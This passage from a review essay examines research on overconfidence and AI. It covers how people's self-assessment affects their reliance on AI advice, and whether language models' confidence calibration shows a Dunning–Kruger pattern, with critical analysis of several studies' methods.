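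The four variables are useful for separating a person's skill from what they achieve with AI. The claim that people judge their ability by AI-assisted output has less support. Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' first study thought they would have scored much lower without ChatGPT, so they didn't attribute their whole score to their own ability. Koch also relies on that research for the claim that AI flattened the Dunning–Kruger gradient, but the evidence for flattening is weak.

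The theory is hard to refute as it stands, because it allows different results depending on where people get their confidence. A proper test would measure all four variables in the same people, with and without AI. Koch acknowledges that several studies he draws on cover only parts of the theory.

### People who overrate themselves may use AI too little

Overconfidence can also lead people to reject good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) found more under-reliance among people who overrated themselves.

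The 249 participants answered each logical reasoning question alone, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final choice. The AI was right on four of every six questions. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right with its help, and the researchers grouped them by whether that estimate was too low, accurate or too high.

| Self-estimate | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right |
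|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% | 65% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% | 58% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% | 27% |

He et al. conclude that people who overrate themselves rely too little on AI as a result, but the causation could easily run the other way. Rejecting good advice lowers a person's score, which can turn their guess about that score into an overestimate. Suppose two people both guess that they got four out of six questions right. One accepted the AI's correct advice and got five, while the other rejected it and got two. The first counts as underrating herself and the second as overrating himself, though both made the same guess. To avoid this problem, researchers would need to measure self-assessment on separate questions before people saw any advice.

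Later results are mixed. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people with poorer calibration rejected more correct advice (a correlation of 0.34) and accepted less incorrect advice (−0.23). That fits He and colleagues' explanation, but lower initial accuracy could also account for some of both correlations. People who were often wrong at first had more chances to reject a correction and fewer chances to give up a right answer.

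In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI missed 3.9% of the opportunities for it to help them, and it misled them on 1.7% of the questions they had initially answered correctly. Strong teams tended to under-rely on AI and weak teams to over-rely on it. In He and colleagues' study, however, the low scorers under-relied on AI, so under-reliance doesn't seem limited to one skill level.

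### Which remedies have worked

Paying people for accuracy changes how they use AI more than how confident they feel. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and gave nothing for "I don't know". Among people with AI, payment raised accuracy from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14% in the three experiments. Paid participants who could choose whether to ask for advice asked for it less often.

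They still rarely admitted that they didn't know. Even with reminders about the money on every question, people with AI admitted it on 8% of questions, compared with 41% for people without AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, payment barely changed how sure AI users felt (76% without payment and 74% with it). Under this scheme, answering pays whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so people who were 74% sure had no financial reason to say they didn't know. Even when paid for honest self-assessment, Sun and colleagues' participants became more overconfident, and Fernandes and colleagues' participants overestimated their scores.

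Immediate feedback looks more promising. Half of Li and colleagues' participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right. Their confidence moved less towards the AI's than the other participants' did, and by the final stage it was no longer clearly closer to the AI's than at the start. Feedback gives people evidence about their own accuracy, but someone has to know the right answer, and often nobody does when people turn to AI.

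Gaole He and colleagues tested a short tutorial that gave participants four practice questions, showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Among the 87 people who took it after misjudging their first score, the average error in self-estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overrated themselves, though this rise could be chance, and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underrated themselves.

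The researchers suggest that the tutorial may have made the second group too confident or put them off the AI. Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation, since luck on the first six questions helped determine who counted as overrating or underrating themselves. Even without a tutorial, both groups would tend to move towards the average and estimate their own performance more accurately. When He and colleagues compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, they found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance. Highlighting the parts of the text that the AI had relied on didn't help either.

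A more direct remedy is to make an AI's wording reflect how likely it is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting the responses in which phrases such as "I am not sure" matched the model's internal probability for its answer. With those responses, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. People's own answers didn't become more accurate, probably because few of them knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

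## Whether language models show the effect themselves

Weaker language models are usually more overconfident than stronger ones, which is the Dunning–Kruger pattern. Some researchers conclude that the models have picked up a human bias, but the pattern would also appear if models attached the same confidence to every answer, and many come close to doing that. There is much less evidence that weaker models are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

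### The evidence for the effect

In *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?*, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave six models multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, a small open model, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The models answered each question and rated their confidence from 0 to 1. Weak models such as Mistral overestimated their accuracy the most. The models were also more overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than in Python and JavaScript.

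Before testing AI advice on people, Sun and colleagues gave 10,000 of their yes-or-no questions to five models. All five were overconfident by 22 to 59 percentage points. GPT-3.5 was the least accurate and most overconfident, and o1 was the most accurate and least overconfident. People who answered a sample of the questions got 66% right, about the same as GPT-4o, but were overconfident by only 4 points.

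The results closest to Kruger and Dunning's account come from medicine. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* compared 12 models and found that the more accurate ones tended to be less confident. The six weakest models averaged 79.6% confidence when they were right and 79.5% when they were wrong. The six strongest averaged 72.5% and 69.4%, so their confidence was lower and slightly better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But the correlation between confidence and accuracy was −0.40, and with 12 models, one that large would occur by chance about one time in five if the two were unrelated.

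In *Scaling Truth* (2025, later published in *Scientific Reports*), Qazi, Khan and colleagues had nine models check 5,000 claims in 47 languages. Professional fact-checkers had already rated each claim true or false. Llama-2 7B, a small model, gave a definite verdict on up to 88% of the claims, and about 60% of those verdicts were right. GPT-4o gave a verdict on fewer than 40% of the claims, and up to 89% of those were right. At those rates, the small model would give about 35 wrong verdicts per 100 claims, and GPT-4o about four.

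### One name for several patterns

These researchers don't all mean the same thing by "the Dunning–Kruger effect." Singh and colleagues report a stronger effect in weaker models, whereas Sun and colleagues report a stronger effect in more advanced ones.

Sun and colleagues use the term "Dunning–Kruger effect" for how fast a model's accuracy falls as its confidence falls. GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time when it stated 100% confidence, but only about 54% of the time when it stated 90%, so it was more overconfident about the answers it was less sure of. Accuracy fell fastest for GPT-4o and o1.

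A steep slope means that small differences in confidence go with large differences in accuracy, which isn't a sign of poor self-knowledge. Confidence accounted for about 7% of the variation in correctness for GPT-4o and o1, compared with 1% for GPT-3.5. The advanced models' confidence stayed in a narrow range near the top of the scale, but it separated right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-3.5's did.

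A more serious problem is that Singh and colleagues' correlations use the wrong measure of overestimation. The researchers also measured confidence by showing a model two questions and asking which it was more confident of answering. They turned many such choices into a rating for each question, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. Their tables define overestimation as stated confidence minus this rating, instead of stated confidence minus accuracy. The rating shows which questions a model is more confident of answering but not how many it expects to get right, so the difference doesn't measure overestimation.

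The difference also rises with performance (correlation +0.775), whereas a Dunning–Kruger effect would require a negative correlation. Singh and colleagues acknowledge in their text that the difference is higher for better models and languages, which contradicts their summary of the results.

The numbers can't all be right either. The rows for the 37 languages and for the six models contain the same three correlations and the same three p-values, the smallest of which is 0.000000018. Six models can't produce a p-value that small, because two rankings of six models would match or reverse perfectly by chance about once in 360 tries. The same three correlations also appear as the baseline for an experiment on only eight languages. The graphs of confidence against accuracy show the familiar pattern and may still be sound, but the tables don't support them.

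Qazi and colleagues measured how often a model gives a verdict, not the probability it assigns to that verdict being right. They counted an answer containing "probably" as no verdict. If GPT-4o answers 40% of claims and gets 89% of those right, it isn't necessarily underestimating its accuracy. It may be declining the claims it would get wrong, or its training may have made it cautious about contested topics. The pattern did remain when the researchers compared accuracy only on claims that every model had answered. But o1-preview didn't fit the pattern, giving verdicts on 72% of claims and getting 84% of those right.

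### Models that always sound equally sure

Suppose five models state 90% confidence in every answer, and they get 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the answers right. They are overconfident by 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 percentage points, so the strongest model looks perfectly calibrated. But a program that printed "90%" after every answer would produce the same confidence ratings. All five models have zero metacognitive sensitivity because their confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. The weak models are therefore no worse than the strong ones at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

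Sun and colleagues' results come close to this. The last column of the table shows how overconfident each model would have been if it had always stated 93% confidence, roughly the average for all five.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Overconfidence at a constant 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 | 32 |
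| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 | 30 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 | 20 |

Only Llama 3.1 differs much from the constant. The other models differ in overconfidence almost entirely because they differ in accuracy. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* similarly found that every model typically stated more than 80% confidence on medical exam questions, whether it was right or wrong.

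Constant confidence can't fully explain the clinical results, in which the better models were less confident. But models of similar skill also differed widely in confidence. GPT-4 got 66% of the clinical questions right and averaged 84% confidence, while Llama-3-70B got 63% right and averaged 57%, a 27-point gap in confidence that skill doesn't explain.

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), Xu, Wen and colleagues told three models to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models stated more confidence as experts and less as laymen, although their accuracy stayed about the same. Their confidence also responded less to the difficulty of the questions than people's confidence does.

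### The hard–easy explanation

Confidence can vary with difficulty and still produce the pattern, as long as it varies too little. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that this hard–easy effect explains the results for models. Across 11 models and six sets of questions, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the law-school admission test, which were hard for them, and nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

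Those question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. It should be nearly certain that its guess for an 80-year-old man is within 20 years, and very unsure that its guess for a newborn is within one year.

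The researchers use US life tables to calculate the true probability that any such guess will be right, adding up the chance of dying at each age within the range for someone who has reached the stated age. They can then compare a model's confidence with an exact probability, so a lucky or unlucky run of questions can't distort the result.

| Margin allowed | Average confidence | True probability | Difference (points) |
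|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 |

The true probability of being right rises by 82 percentage points between the hardest and easiest questions, but the models' confidence rises by only 46. Incompetence can't explain this gap, because the models guessed nearly as well as anyone could. Their guesses had a better than 50% chance of being right on average, compared with 57% for the best possible guesses. The one-year questions are hard because nobody can predict a death that precisely.

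LifeEval also shows that models differ in how well their confidence tracks their chance of being right. It compared five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, with six ordinary chat models. The two groups' guesses were about equally good, with an average chance of being right of 54% for the reasoning models and 53% for the chat models, but the reasoning models averaged 54% confidence and the chat models 67%. The correlation between confidence and the true chance of being right was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, was 4 points for reasoning models and 15 for chat models.

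Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model from 2024, behaved almost exactly like the constant-confidence models in the example above. Its overconfidence rose by one point for every point of difficulty, which means its confidence hardly changed as difficulty increased.

The hard–easy effect describes the average model well, but it doesn't explain why only some models' confidence responds to difficulty. One likely reason is that those models work through the probabilities before answering. However, the chat models also included some older and smaller systems, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

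### Do models have self-knowledge to lose?

For the dual-burden explanation to apply to language models, a model's confidence must depend on some insight into its own abilities. On average, models' confidence is about as accurate as people's. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* found that, across several tasks, models' confidence was more accurate than people's in 13 of 24 comparisons, equally accurate in four and less accurate in seven. But a model could do this well by recognising which questions are generally hard, without any insight into its own abilities.

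Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to determine whether models' predictions of their own success reflect their individual abilities or only a rough estimate of which questions are hard. They asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six sets, then compared the models in pairs. If the predictions reflect individual abilities, a model that says "yes" to a question should be more likely to get it right than one that says "no". If they reflect only the question's general difficulty, it shouldn't matter which model said "yes".

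The researchers summarised each pair with a correlation, which would be 1 if the more confident model always did better and 0 if confidence made no difference. The average was 0.04 on general knowledge and 0.03 on olympiad mathematics. Even these small values could arise without self-knowledge, because a strong model that always answers yes will tend to beat a weak one that often answers no. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy, the relationship disappeared in every set except one, which contained competition mathematics problems.

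The exception arose because reasoning models, when the researchers asked whether they could solve a problem, often solved it before replying. Their confidence was informative only in comparison with that of models that didn't do this. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because the model is checking an attempt instead of judging its abilities in advance. The distinction may not matter to a user who wants to know whether to trust an answer.

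A model's confidence therefore seems to predict other models' success about as well as its own. In six of seven comparisons, the average of all the models' replies predicted a model's success better than that model's own replies did, and the seventh was practically a tie. Some of that advantage may come from averaging, which partly cancels out different models' mistakes.

The test allowed only yes-or-no replies, so a model with 60% confidence and one with 95% would often give the same reply. The models also gave this reply before answering the question, while the dual burden is about recognising mistakes in an answer already given. Moran and Whiting didn't test people, who also judge their chances partly by how hard a question looks.

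Some evidence suggests that models contain more information about whether their answers are right than their stated confidence reveals. In the medical exam study, the internal probability a model assigned to its chosen answer was high more often for right answers than for wrong ones, even though its stated confidence was high for both. In three of the six sets in Moran and Whiting's tests, a simple program that counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in a model's reasoning predicted its success better than the model's own replies did.

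Models are also more confident in answers that appear to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models questions with answers and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Each answer appeared either in the model's own earlier message or in the user's. On general-knowledge questions, models were 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer seemed to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

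The researchers placed each question's four options in the model's message one at a time, so the "own" answers included many that the model wouldn't have chosen. The bias therefore comes from where the answer appears, not from the model's earlier reasons for choosing it. Smaller models were not consistently more biased. When the researchers asked for a percentage, the larger version showed the bigger bias in two of the three model families, but with another method the smaller version did in all three.

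Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared the basic version of each model with the version trained to follow instructions. The extra training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but raised calibration error by 13 points, so the models became slightly better at the questions and much worse at judging their answers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that skill and self-judgment improve together, as they did in Kruger and Dunning's training experiment, where students who learned the logic became better at judging their answers.

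### Results for newer models

In July 2026, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

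Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time. A model can score worse than this and still be perfectly calibrated, because the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. For example, a model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24.

Calibration error is a fairer comparison, and the stronger models still do better on it. The five most accurate models had errors of 7 to 9 points, compared with 12 to 34 for the four least accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, as high scorers often are in human studies. Flash-Lite was the least accurate model, and its confidence had little to do with whether it was right. It may be the best candidate for a dual burden in these studies, but one model isn't enough to establish a general rule.
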